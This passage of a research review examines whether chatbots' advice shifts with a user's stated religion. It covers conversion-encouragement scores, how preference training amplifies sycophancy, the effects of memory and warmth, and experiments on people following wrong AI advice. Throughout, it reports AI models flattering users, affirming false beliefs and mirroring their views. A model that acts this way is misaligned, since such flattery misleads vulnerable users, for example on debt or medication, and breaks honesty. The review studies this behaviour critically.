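Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in another study from the consortium, *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*. They wrote as a user who had belonged to one religion all their life, now felt drawn to another, and wanted the model's thoughts. They asked each model 182 questions, covering every possible move in both directions between 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics.

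One of those models, GPT 5.4, then scored all 3,640 replies from 1 (strongly discouraging the change) to 7 (strongly encouraging it). To check the scores, six people rated 28 of them. GPT 5.4 came within one point of their consensus 88% of the time. It differed from them on some of Gemini's replies, which tended to suggest combining the old faith with the new one. The human raters took this as encouragement to convert, but GPT 5.4 often did not.

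Israelsen and colleagues used two measures to separate general encouragement from favouritism. For each religion, J is a model's average score when the user wants to join, and L is its average score when the user wants to leave.

supportiveness = average of (J + L − 8) across religions

asymmetry = average of |J − L| across religions

The 8 is twice the midpoint of the scale, so a neutral model scores zero on supportiveness. Suppose a model scores 6 for joining every religion and 6 for leaving it. Its supportiveness is 4 and its asymmetry is 0, because it encourages joining and leaving equally. Suppose another model scores 5 for joining and 3 for leaving half of the religions, and 3 for joining and 5 for leaving the other half. Its supportiveness is 0 and its asymmetry is 2.

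The first of these hypothetical models is sycophantic and backs whatever change the user feels drawn to. Most of the real models leaned towards encouragement, which Israelsen and colleagues suggest may partly reflect sycophancy. Anthropic's models were the exception and leaned towards discouragement. But every model encouraged some conversions more than others, at least to some extent, and sycophancy cannot explain that difference. On average, the models favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. The odds that a model would encourage someone to join the Jehovah's Witnesses were 67% lower than for the Catholic Church.

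On average, the models look almost neutral toward Buddhism, but only because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it while four others, including GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.20, strongly disfavoured it. A Buddhist who asked two chatbots about leaving the religion might get quite different advice.

Scores depended on both the user's current religion and the one they wanted to join. The desired religion accounted for 17.9% of the variation in scores and the current one for 12.3%, and the models also differed in how they treated these religions. In some replies, the model used the current faith as a reason to stay. Llama 4 Maverick told a Catholic drawn to agnosticism to consider exploring their doubts through prayer, scripture and conversations with spiritual leaders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked a Catholic drawn to Buddhism whether they had explored Catholic contemplative traditions as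 thoroughly. By contrast, DeepSeek Chat v3.1 called an atheist's interest in Sikhism "a positive and understandable exploration".

This is the best evidence here that a stated religion can change the substance of a model's advice. It does not show that the advice was wrong, because whether to convert has no answer that a researcher can mark as correct. Some differences may also reflect real features of the religions. For example, some faiths do not seek converts, and people who leave others can lose their families. Israelsen and colleagues therefore avoid calling the asymmetries bias.

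They also tested the models without memory, user profiles or earlier conversation. The instructions for scoring replies described the task as detecting bias, which may have influenced both GPT 5.4 and the human raters. But the overall pattern held when they changed the phrasing, for example by having the user say they had already decided to convert.

### How training can reward agreement

Sycophancy is the most obvious way that knowing a user's religion could lead a model to give a wrong answer. Part of the explanation lies in how developers train models on human preferences. The process usually begins with a model that can already write fluent answers. It produces two answers to the same prompt, A and B, and a person called a rater picks the better one. After many such comparisons, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score, r, that predicts the raters'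 choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

Suppose raters compare many pairs of answers that are equally good, but only one answer in each pair agrees with the user. If they choose the agreeable answer 60% of the time, the reward model, which is trained only to predict their choices, learns to score it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

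In the last step, the developer tunes the original model to produce answers with higher scores. This can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength β, for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal mathematical solution, a difference of 0.41 in reward multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.41/β). If the original model gave the two answers equally often and β is 1, the tuned model will give the agreeable answer 60% of the time, the same rate at which raters preferred it. If β is 0.1, it will give that answer about 98% of the time.

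Raters also reward accuracy, which can outweigh agreement when they can check the answer. A rater who works out the interest on the woman's credit card will probably reject the advice to make the minimum payment, even if it is kindly worded. The danger is greatest when a false answer is hard to spot, because raters then reward accuracy less but still reward agreement. They may be especially poor judges of an answer that mixes finance with the theology of a religion they don't know.

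This can happen even if the raters don't share the user's faith. If a prompt begins "As a Christian, I believe God wants me to keep my savings", an atheist rater might prefer the reply that affirms this belief because it seems more helpful to the user. The model could then learn a general rule to match whatever the user appears to believe, and apply it to religions that rarely appeared in the comparisons. This is an inference from how the training works, and researchers have not shown it for religion.

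An early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), provides evidence for the general mechanism. Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed human preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. People and reward models also sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A user whose beliefs have just been affirmed has an obvious reason to click thumbs-up.

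### Profiles and memory

Most early tests of sycophancy put the user's opinion in the prompt. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether a model becomes more agreeable just because it knows more about the user, as a model with memory does. The study collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and compared models' answers with and without those conversations as context. It looked separately at whether a model was overly affirming and whether it reflected the user's own viewpoint.

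Models generally became more agreeable when they had information about the user, though the size of the effect varied by model and type of context. The largest increases came with memory profiles, which are short summaries of what a model has learned about someone. A profile raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement by 45%. Some models became more agreeable even when the added text was artificial and did not come from a user, so personal information cannot fully explain the effect.

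The viewpoint results are more relevant to religion. Models mirrored users' views more only when they could accurately infer those views, so the name of a user's religion would not be enough. "I'm a Catholic" reveals little about someone's view of the age of the Earth, since the Catholic Church does not require its members to believe in a young one. "I'm a Christian and I think Genesis gives the real dates" reveals much more. A model with a memory of a user's remarks over months might be able to infer the same belief even if she never stated it directly.

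But the study does not show that including a person's religion in a profile makes a model less accurate. It was small and did not isolate faith from everything else in the conversations, and an overly affirming reply to a personal question is not necessarily false. In its account of its 2025 update, OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

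### The cost of training for warmth

Religious advice is often warm, with blessings, reassurance and talk of peace. Training a model to be warm may be a problem in itself. Ibrahim and colleagues, mentioned earlier, trained five language models of different sizes to give warmer, more empathetic responses, and report the results in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025).

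They then tested the warm models and the originals on tasks with checkable answers. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher. They more often promoted conspiracy theories, got facts wrong and gave poor medical advice. They were also more likely to confirm a user's false belief, especially when the user's message expressed sadness. Yet they performed about as well as the originals on standard tests of ability, so a developer who relied on those tests could easily have missed the problem.

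The sadness result matters for religious users because people often turn to faith, and perhaps to a chatbot, when they are grieving or afraid. A widow might tell a chatbot that she has stopped taking her heart tablets because God will look after her now. A warm model inclined to comfort her could confirm the mistake when she needs someone to correct it.

Ibrahim and colleagues changed the models through further training, which can alter behaviour far beyond tone, so their result does not show that every warm answer is less accurate. A user who tells an ordinary chatbot that she is a Christian does not change its training, and she may get a warmer reply with the same facts. The finding applies most clearly to a company that trains its own gentle, pastoral chatbot and checks only its tone.

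### Whether a stated faith changes the facts

Even taken together, these results do not show that chatbots tell believers what they want to hear about factual questions. There seems to be no well-established test in which researchers asked current models about, say, the age of the Earth, vaccines and credit card debt, and changed only the user's stated religion.

In *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026*, Graham and Noble (2026) tested 46 models for Évangile 21, a French-language evangelical organisation, and found that scores on ethical questions changed significantly when the question included the words "according to Christianity". This doesn't show how answers change when a model knows the user's religion, because those words ask for the Christian position, and a user who only mentions being a Christian has not asked for it. "Is divorce wrong?" and "Is divorce wrong according to Christianity?"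 can have different correct answers, and a model that responded identically to both would be ignoring what the user asked.

A model should change some answers according to the user's faith. Some nasal flu vaccines contain gelatine from pigs, and a Muslim parent may reasonably want to know that, though the parent's faith doesn't alter how well the vaccine protects a child. Similarly, a Muslim who avoids interest may not want a savings account that pays 4%, even if it is the best choice financially. Advice that ignored this would be worse, even though the user's faith doesn't change the interest rate.

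A useful test would therefore separate factual questions from requests for advice that properly depends on a person's values. Researchers could ask each factual question in three ways: with no mention of religion, with the user's religion stated, and with both the religion and a false belief stated. If a model gives the Earth's age as about 4.5 billion years in the first two cases but 6,000 years in the third, it is deferring to the stated belief, not to the religion. If the answer already changes in the second case, the model is adjusting it to fit beliefs it associates with the religion.

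Researchers should also test users who state the same false belief but mention no religion. Otherwise, a model that gives in to anyone who sounds confident would appear to give in to Christians in particular. The researchers would also need to record omissions as well as false statements. A chatbot could tell the woman with the card that stewardship means keeping something in reserve, never mention the 24% interest, and still pass a test that checked only whether each sentence was true.

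## Why agreement on values makes a source seem more reliable

The woman with the credit card cannot see how often her chatbot is right, so she has to estimate it from what she can see, including whether it agrees with her. If she already believes that a faithful steward keeps her savings intact and the chatbot tells her so, she may think better of both the chatbot and her plan. That inference is sometimes sound, but it fails when her belief is false or when the chatbot would have agreed with anybody. She may also trust a like-minded source for reasons that have little to do with evidence.

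### When agreement counts as evidence

Suppose a user thinks it 60% likely that an assistant is reliable, meaning that it gets yes-or-no questions right 90% of the time, and 40% likely that it does no better than a coin toss. She should expect its next answer to be correct with a probability of 74% (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5). The assistant then affirms something she is certain is true. She would expect that from a reliable assistant 90% of the time and from an unreliable one 50% of the time. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

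P(reliable | it agrees) = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.54 / 0.74 ≈ 0.73

Her confidence that the assistant is reliable should rise from 60% to 73%, and the expected accuracy of its next answer from 74% to 79%. The calculation is valid, but it assumes her own belief is correct, and other assumptions give different results.

| Assumption | Chance that a reliable assistant agrees | Chance that an unreliable one agrees | Probability that it is reliable, after it agrees | Expected accuracy of its next answer |
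|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her belief is certainly true | 90% | 50% | 73% | 79% |
| Her belief is 70% likely to be true | 66% | 50% | 66% | 77% |
| Her belief is certainly false | 10% | 50% | 23% | 59% |
| The assistant agrees with everyone | 100% | 100% | 60% | 74% |

A reliable assistant would rarely affirm a false belief, so anyone who knew the belief was false would lower the probability that the assistant is reliable to 23%. The woman wrongly thinks she will be better off keeping her savings intact, so the same reply raises her estimate to 73%.

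Being less certain of her belief reduces this effect, but her confidence in the belief and her confidence in the assistant can still reinforce each other. If she is 70% sure of her belief, the assistant's agreement should raise her confidence in the belief to about 87% and in the assistant to 66%.

If the assistant agrees with everyone, its agreement carries no information, and neither figure should move. Most users will not know whether it does. A user who is certain of her belief but thinks the assistant has an even chance of agreeing with everyone should raise her confidence that it is reliable only from 60% to 66%. If she never considers that possibility, she will count each agreement as fresh evidence, and after five on separate questions she will be 97% sure that the assistant is reliable.

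Agreement on values is even weaker evidence of accuracy. A chatbot can calculate interest correctly without affirming that all money belongs to God. Religious language is evidence of accuracy only if accurate chatbots use it more often than inaccurate ones. In Khan and colleagues' financial emails, such language was mainly a sign that the prompt had named a faith.

### Goodwill and competence

Few people do this arithmetic. Psychologists have proposed several other ways shared values could raise trust, and more than one may operate at once.

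People can take shared values as a sign of goodwill. Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, take this idea from Siegrist and colleagues, who argued that people trust an agency when they feel that it shares their goals, values and opinions. They also cite a study by Vaske and colleagues of wildfire management in Colorado, in which people who saw the US Department of Agriculture's values as more similar to their own tended to trust it more. This makes sense for someone who cannot judge each decision. A resident may not know whether foresters should burn a particular hillside, but he can guess whether they share his values.

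People may also find AI lacking in goodwill. In an experiment on ethical decisions, *Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) found that participants considered human experts more morally trustworthy than AI but less capable. If people already consider chatbots competent, they might also trust one morally if it appears to share their faith. This is only a guess, because the experiment didn't test a religious AI.

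People can also mistake shared values for competence. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010) asked why the public disagrees about facts on which most experts agree. Their sample was 1,500 US adults, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus*. Participants judged whether a fictional scientist with strong credentials was an expert, and the researchers varied the position he took. When he described climate change as an established risk, people with individualistic values, who tend to be attached to commerce and industry, were over 70 percentage points less likely to call him an expert than those with egalitarian values.

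*Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* sets out the theory behind this work, that groups credit or dismiss evidence of risk in ways that fit their views of how society should be organised. Ordinary lapses in reasoning would not explain the result, because they would not divide people by their values. But a Bayesian who was sure that climate change is harmless would also rate the scientist lower, so the gap alone does not show that participants reasoned badly from their beliefs.

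Kahan and colleagues grouped people by social outlook, not religion. A shared creed might likewise signal both goodwill and competence, but the effect across faiths is harder to predict. A Hindu might discount an assistant that quotes the Gospels because it speaks for another religion, or might prefer a devout adviser of any faith to a secular one. None of the experiments in this section assigned the source a religion, so they did not test these possibilities.

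### Familiarity and relevance

The Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory of persuasion, describes two ways people process a message. On the central route, they think carefully about the arguments, and any change in their attitudes tends to last. On the peripheral route, they respond to superficial cues, and the change tends to be temporary. Yazan and colleagues argue that an answer tailored to the user's background could work through both routes. It feels familiar, which people may take as a sign that the source is trustworthy. It also feels relevant, which gives them a reason to think harder.

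The theory therefore does not predict whether religious framing should make people more careful or less. A Muslim who asks about a loan might accept an answer full of familiar phrases because it sounds like his imam. Or he might read it closely because it touches on something that matters to him. Even then, he might miss an error in the repayment period because he was concentrating on whether the chatbot had applied a verse fairly.

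Yazan and colleagues also cite an argument by Teeny and Matz that tailoring a message to a trait should not make it more persuasive to someone who gives that trait little weight. If this is right, a verse would do little to persuade someone who ticks "Christian" on a form but gives their faith little weight. Studies that put all Christians in one group could then miss an effect on the devout.

### Less checking of welcome answers

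People may also look less hard for mistakes in an answer they like. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) cite their own earlier finding that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can reduce people's scrutiny of its reasoning. They also cite a meta-analysis on people's tendency to seek information that confirms their beliefs. If the woman would rather keep her savings, she may work out the interest to check a chatbot's advice to pay off her card, but accept advice to keep the savings without checking it.

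This could cause a lot of overreliance without changing her opinion of the chatbot. Suppose she checks 80% of the answers she dislikes and 20% of those she likes, and always finds the mistake when she checks. She will then accept 20% of the wrong answers she dislikes and 80% of those she likes.

Religious framing also gives the user reasons for the answer, which might discourage checking. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge AI answers, half of them wrong, to difficult science and maths problems. Adding an argument for the answer raised acceptance of correct answers from 61% to 75%. Calculated from the same figures, acceptance of wrong answers rose by only three to five percentage points. They conclude that explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, but with 25 people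 in each group, the smaller rise for wrong answers could easily be chance.

### Experiments on shared values and trust in AI

Mehrotra and colleagues tested this link directly with 89 people aged 22 to 32, recruited through university mailing lists. A questionnaire ranked ten values, such as security, tradition and achievement, by their importance to each participant. Five artificial agents then advised participants on how to enter a building and rescue a hostage. Every agent reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, then added suggestions that reflected a different pair of the participant's values, from the two ranked highest to the two ranked lowest. For example, an agent that promoted self-direction and security let participants choose their equipment but told them to hand the kidnapper to the police.

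The manipulation failed, since participants rated the agent based on their third- and fourth-ranked values as more similar to them than the one based on their top two. The researchers therefore dropped the five categories and compared participants' ratings of similarity with their ratings of trust. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.46, and perceived similarity accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust. Perceived similarity also correlated with seeing the agent as benevolent (0.47), which fits the idea that people take shared values as a sign of goodwill.

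This is much weaker evidence than a successful experiment would have given. Participants rated similarity and trust together, straight after hearing each agent, so someone who liked an agent's advice may have scored the agent highly on both. When choosing an agent to take into the building, more than 72% picked the one they had ranked highest on both, but they could not check whether its advice was good, and the researchers included no wrong advice.

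Shared values may not be enough to earn trust if the results disappoint. In simulations reported in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), a person's trust in a robot rose when their attitudes to risk were roughly similar, and a mismatch reduced trust most when the danger was high. But trust was very low when both were extremely cautious and the danger was low, because the robot seemed to be missing out on short-term rewards. The simulations used a mathematical model of trust, so the results depend on its assumptions.

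Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, measured behaviour instead. They asked 149 people in India and the US to write short texts, on subjects such as a favourite food or holiday, with an AI that suggested the next few words. Three of the four groups first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, compiled from GPT-4o's answers to 15 World Values Survey questions. The AI supplied 36% of the text in the group that saw no chart and 24% in the group that saw the chart before answering any questions about their own values. The other two groups' reductions were smaller and not statistically significant.

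Among people who saw the chart, those whose values differed more from the AI's used less of its text. Differences on social questions accounted for most of this. Differences on religious questions had almost no association with reliance (coefficient −0.004, standard error 0.011). This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing the effect of religious agreement, but the analysis was exploratory, the AI did not speak as a believer, and accepting a suggested phrase about Diwali is very different from accepting a wrong answer about a debt.

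### Changing one's mind

Narayanan, Yu and colleagues asked participants to decide who should receive a kidney (*How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, 2023). Some saw recommendations from an AI with ethical values similar to their own, some from an AI with dissimilar values, and others saw none. When the AI disagreed with them, participants changed their decisions more often if its values were similar to theirs. Yet the dissimilar AI had a larger effect overall, presumably because it disagreed with participants more often.

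The similar AI's advantage came from the values in its recommendations, not from participants perceiving it as similar. If the same holds for religion, a chatbot could gain influence by repeatedly recommending what a believer would choose, without mentioning a faith. The study could not measure overreliance, because people can reasonably disagree about who should get a kidney.

Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, did include wrong advice, but they varied how closely the machine's mistakes, rather than its values, matched people's. They first gave each of 305 people one of three tasks: guessing whether someone in a photograph was over 21, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater wanted to see their date again. They used the results to build equally accurate machine advisers, some wrong on the questions people found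 hardest, some on the questions people found easiest, and some at random. Another 596 people then answered 50 questions each, giving an answer before and after seeing a machine's advice. They learned the correct answers during the first half, and earned or lost 10 cents per question in the second.

Participants rated the machines with humanlike mistakes as more accurate than those with the opposite pattern, by about six percentage points, although there was no difference. When a machine disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 43% of the time if its mistakes were humanlike and 26% if they were the opposite. The coefficients in the paper's statistical model allow a breakdown by whether the advice was right:

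| Machine's mistakes | Right advice followed after disagreement | Wrong advice followed after disagreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like people's | 46.7% | 33.7% | 13.0 points |
| Random | 36.6% | 21.0% | 15.6 points |
| Opposite to people's | 35.7% | 12.2% | 23.5 points |

People followed the humanlike machine more often whether its advice was right or wrong, but the increase was larger for wrong advice. This is probably partly because the humanlike machine was wrong on hard questions, where people who had the right answer may have been guessing and were easily talked out of it. The opposite machine was wrong on easy questions, where people could see the mistake. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the difference came from trust in a similar source.

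Participants changed their answer less than 2% of the time when the machine agreed with them, whichever machine they had. This does not prove that agreement stopped them from checking, because they might rarely have changed their answer without advice either. But a machine that shares people's blind spots will tend to agree with them on the questions they get wrong, so its agreement won't help them catch those mistakes.

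### Sharing reasons without sharing conclusions

Religious framing can match a user's reasons without matching her preferred decision. Park and colleagues separated the two in a study of 121 people in the US and UK, who completed a values questionnaire and then read three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. One dilemma was whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. For a participant who valued caring for others above achievement, the replies were as follows:

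| What the adviser shared | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows care for the friend |
| Decision only | Go to the party | It demonstrates competence and builds a reputation |
| Reasons only | Stay home | Caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself |

When participants chose which adviser to ask about a similar decision, they picked the one that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that shared both their reasons and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time. The adviser that shared only their reasons led the one that shared both by 8.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 13.7).

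Park and colleagues suggest that people may want alternatives that still respect what they care about. This is plausible, but the study's design allows other explanations. The researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking, so some participants may have picked the "opposing" adviser because they agreed with it. Sharing reasons also made no detectable difference between the two advisers that recommended the same decision (1.9 points, p = 0.54). The study had no adviser that differed from the participant on both the decision and the reasons, so there was no fully mismatched source for comparison.

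The preference also disappeared when participants chose advisers for new tasks without seeing their replies. They declined all three advisers 12% of the time when they wanted a consultation, 27% when they wanted a draft message, and 38% when the adviser would act for them. Participants who held one value much more strongly than its rival were the most reluctant. In the drafting task, they chose no adviser about 41% of the time, compared with 16% for those with the weakest preferences. If devout users are similar, they will not automatically trust a chatbot that shares their values.

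All the choices were hypothetical, and the dilemmas had no right answers. The study measured whom people would ask, not whose advice they would take. Still, it suggests that people will listen to a conclusion they did not favour if it comes with reasons they accept. A chatbot that appealed to stewardship could therefore help the woman with the credit card by persuading her to pay it off, or hurt someone who was about to pay hers off by persuading her to wait.

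### When a like-minded source deserves trust

When people are deciding what to do, it can be reasonable for them to rely on someone who shares their values, because the right choice depends partly on what they want. Mehrotra and colleagues give the example of someone who cares more about a building's cost than its looks, and would probably trust an architect who had shown the same priority.

Suppose a Jewish man who keeps the Sabbath gets a job offer that pays $8,000 a year more but includes Saturday shifts. He would give up far more than $8,000 to keep his Saturdays free. An adviser who regards Saturday as an ordinary working day might tell him to accept, while one who shares his observance would tell him to refuse. Both may be right about the pay, but the observant adviser gives him better advice. Her observance does not, however, help her with the factual question of whether the employer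 would let him swap shifts.

A shared background sometimes brings factual knowledge. A Jain who avoids onions and garlic has good reason to ask another Jain which local restaurants cook without them. But a chatbot has not lived as a Jain, and a user who mentions her religion gives it no new information about restaurants. The cue might usefully lead it to include facts it would otherwise have left out, but it does not make those facts more accurate.

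A person's faith can also be evidence of goodwill because it is hard to fake. A deacon who gives bad financial advice to a member of his church will see her again on Sunday, and could damage a reputation he may have spent years earning there. A chatbot takes no such risk and can use Christian language with one user and Hindu language with the next, so the values it expresses are weak evidence that it would serve a user's interests. A church's own assistant, with a fixed creed, would be a better guide to that church's values, but the creed would not make it more reliable about interest rates.

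Preferring like-minded sources can leave each group confident about the facts without making either more accurate. According to Yale Scientific, Kahan and colleagues compared two cultural groups and found that both tended to believe the scientific consensus was on their side. When the researchers checked these beliefs against expert consensus reports, neither group was more likely than the other to be correct across the three issues they studied.

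Many real questions mix facts and values, and religious language can make it hard to tell them apart. "A faithful steward guards her reserves" sounds like a statement of values, and the woman with the card may be right that it describes hers well. But the chatbot's advice to keep the savings and make the minimum payment also depends on the claim that this will leave her with more in reserve. She can test that claim by comparing the 4% her savings earn with the 24% her card charges, and the result doesn't depend on whether she and the chatbot agree about stewardship.

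## Experiments on whether tailored advice is followed when it is wrong

No published experiment appears to have tested whether religious framing makes people follow wrong AI advice more often. The studies closest to this subject looked only at what chatbots write. Like the study by Khan and colleagues, *Sacred or Secular?* (2025) analysed emails in which ChatGPT played a financial adviser. The emails were often warm and contained religious greetings and scripture when the adviser and client shared a religion, but kept to standard investment language when their religions differed.

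An experiment that used these emails could not separate the effects of scripture, shared faith and a warm tone, because the emails contained all three. Other experiments have isolated non-religious features, such as a friendly tone, a colleague's voice or references to someone's job. Only some of them included advice the researchers knew was wrong. Their results also have to be compared with a baseline, because people follow many wrong answers even from chatbots that have no information about them.

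### Wrong answers without tailoring

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which tempts people to give a quick wrong answer. In the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some questions and wrong on others.

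Participants chose to consult the chatbot on more than half of the questions. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that the first experiment had 359 participants in a laboratory and another 81 online. In that experiment, a correct chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points compared with working alone, and a faulty one lowered it by 15 points. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

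The overreliance rate could be much higher than the 15-point drop, because participants did not have to consult the chatbot and would have got some questions wrong without it. Suppose that people working alone get half the questions right, and that people with a faulty chatbot consult it on half of them. If they follow 60% of the wrong answers they receive, and are right half the time when they reject one, they will get 35% of all the questions right, which is a drop of 15 points with an overreliance rate of 60%.

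Using the chatbot also made participants more confident, even when its answers were wrong. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and gave them feedback after each question, but a faulty chatbot still reduced accuracy. So carelessness about the outcome cannot fully explain the effect. A person who could lose $600 a year by following bad advice has a stronger reason to check than someone answering a puzzle, but she will rarely get feedback so quickly.

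The people most likely to surrender were those who trusted AI more, scored lower on fluid intelligence, and had a lower need for cognition (enjoyed effortful thinking less). *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), in which advisers argued for right or wrong answers, also found that low need for cognition was the part of a susceptibility questionnaire most clearly related to persuasion. None of these traits measures religiosity, so the results give no reason to expect believers to surrender more or less than anyone else.

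Wrong advice may also stop people from noticing that they need help. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that advice does this even when it is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. Without a chatbot, the woman with the credit card might have admitted she didn't know what to do and asked a friend who works in a bank.

"Surrender" may be too harsh a word for some of this behaviour. Chatbots usually answer short reasoning questions well, and participants had no reason to expect hidden instructions that made theirs give wrong answers. Trusting the chatbot could be a sensible policy even though it failed in these experiments. The experiments show that people are bad at noticing a chatbot's errors, but they don't measure how often such errors harm ordinary users.

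AI advice does not always change what people do, either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to make a donation decision with real stakes after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or receiving no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Donation decisions did not differ between the three groups, perhaps because people have firmer views about giving away money than about the answer to a question such as the price of a ball.

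### Peer and official voices

The experiment by Wadhwa and colleagues comes closest to a test of identity, because one of their chatbots was made to sound as if it knew the participant's colleagues. They wrote replies in four voices. When asked about the right age to give a baby the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis, the neutral bot stated only the schedule. A second bot said that 84% of health workers in the area gave it at birth. A third said that Radhika, a local health worker, recommended this. The fourth cited Health Department guidelines. In a pilot, five workers all correctly described whose voice each of the last three bots seemed to use.

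The 61 workers in the main study judged routine questions like this one, then harder questions where official advice clashes with life in the villages. For example, a mother wants to give birth in a clinic but her family objects. The correct reply was to keep counselling the family, and the incorrect one was to stop. The percentages in the paper imply these counts of wrong answers followed:

| Chatbot's voice | Routine questions | Harder questions | Both |
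|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10 of 18 | 8 of 15 | 55% |
| What most colleagues do | 8 of 14 | 12 of 15 | 69% |
| A colleague's story | 18 of 20 | 16 of 16 | 94% |
| Health Department | 1 of 11 | 1 of 14 | 8% |

Compared with the neutral voice, the colleague's story raised overreliance by about 40 points and the official voice lowered it by 47. Workers still followed 90% of the official voice's correct advice, compared with 84% for the neutral voice and 86% for the colleague's story, so the official voice did not just make them suspicious of all advice.

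On routine questions, both the story and the official voice differed significantly from the neutral one (p = 0.025 and 0.030). Wadhwa and colleagues report the same regression coefficients for the harder questions, but this must be a mistake. The coefficients match the routine percentages, and an ordinary logistic regression cannot give a finite estimate when every worker in a group follows the wrong advice. The mistake probably does not matter much, because an exact test on the counts for the harder questions gives p-values of about 0.002 for the story and 0.014 for the official voice.

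The interviews suggest why the story worked. One worker saw a wrong reply that said not to give the MR vaccine later if a child had missed it at nine months. She had never heard of this rule, but the bot added that a colleague at her health centre had given the same advice. Although the bot had invented this colleague, the worker "didn't think twice before agreeing" and supposed that the rule was an update she had missed. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that some of what they count as overreliance may be a sensible habit of trusting peers, which workers extended to a bot that imitated one.

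The voices also made different claims, which may account for part of the gap. A worker who remembers her training can reject the false claim that "Health Department guidelines say you should not insist." But "A colleague stopped counselling when the family resisted" could be true, even though the colleague was wrong to stop. The same would apply to religious advice. A user can look up whether the Bible forbids using savings to pay a debt, but she cannot check a story about a couple at church who kept their savings and did well.

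There are other reasons why a believer might respond to a cleric's voice differently from how these women responded to the Health Department's. Some of them associated official channels with blame. One said she stopped asking about her mistakes after a supervisor scolded her in front of 15 colleagues for a typing error. A Catholic who is fond of her priest, by contrast, might hear a priestly chatbot as both an authority and a friend. The workers had also never used a chatbot based on a language model, so they may have been less wary than experienced users of a machine that sounds like a colleague.

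### Warmth and the decision to check

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested the effect of warmth alone in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person, and showed a chatbot's answer beside each one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants received either a neutral chatbot or a warm one that began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to keep exploring the topic. The warm answers were rewritten from the neutral ones, so both chatbots made the same factual claims. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

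When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often (p = 0.030). In the statistical model, a typical participant's estimated chance of agreeing with a wrong answer rose from about a third to about a half. Yet the warm chatbot did not detectably reduce accuracy on those questions (p = 0.347). Each question had three wrong options, and the chatbot endorsed only one, so warmth may have moved some people from another wrong answer to the chatbot's, which would not lower accuracy.

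The evidence for an effect of warmth is also fairly weak. Yazan and colleagues predicted that a warm style would increase agreement in general, but the increase across right and wrong answers together was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). They included warmth in at least eight models, and a p-value of 0.030 would not be significant after a standard correction for that many tests. The result is worth repeating in a larger sample, but it does not establish that warmth causes overreliance.

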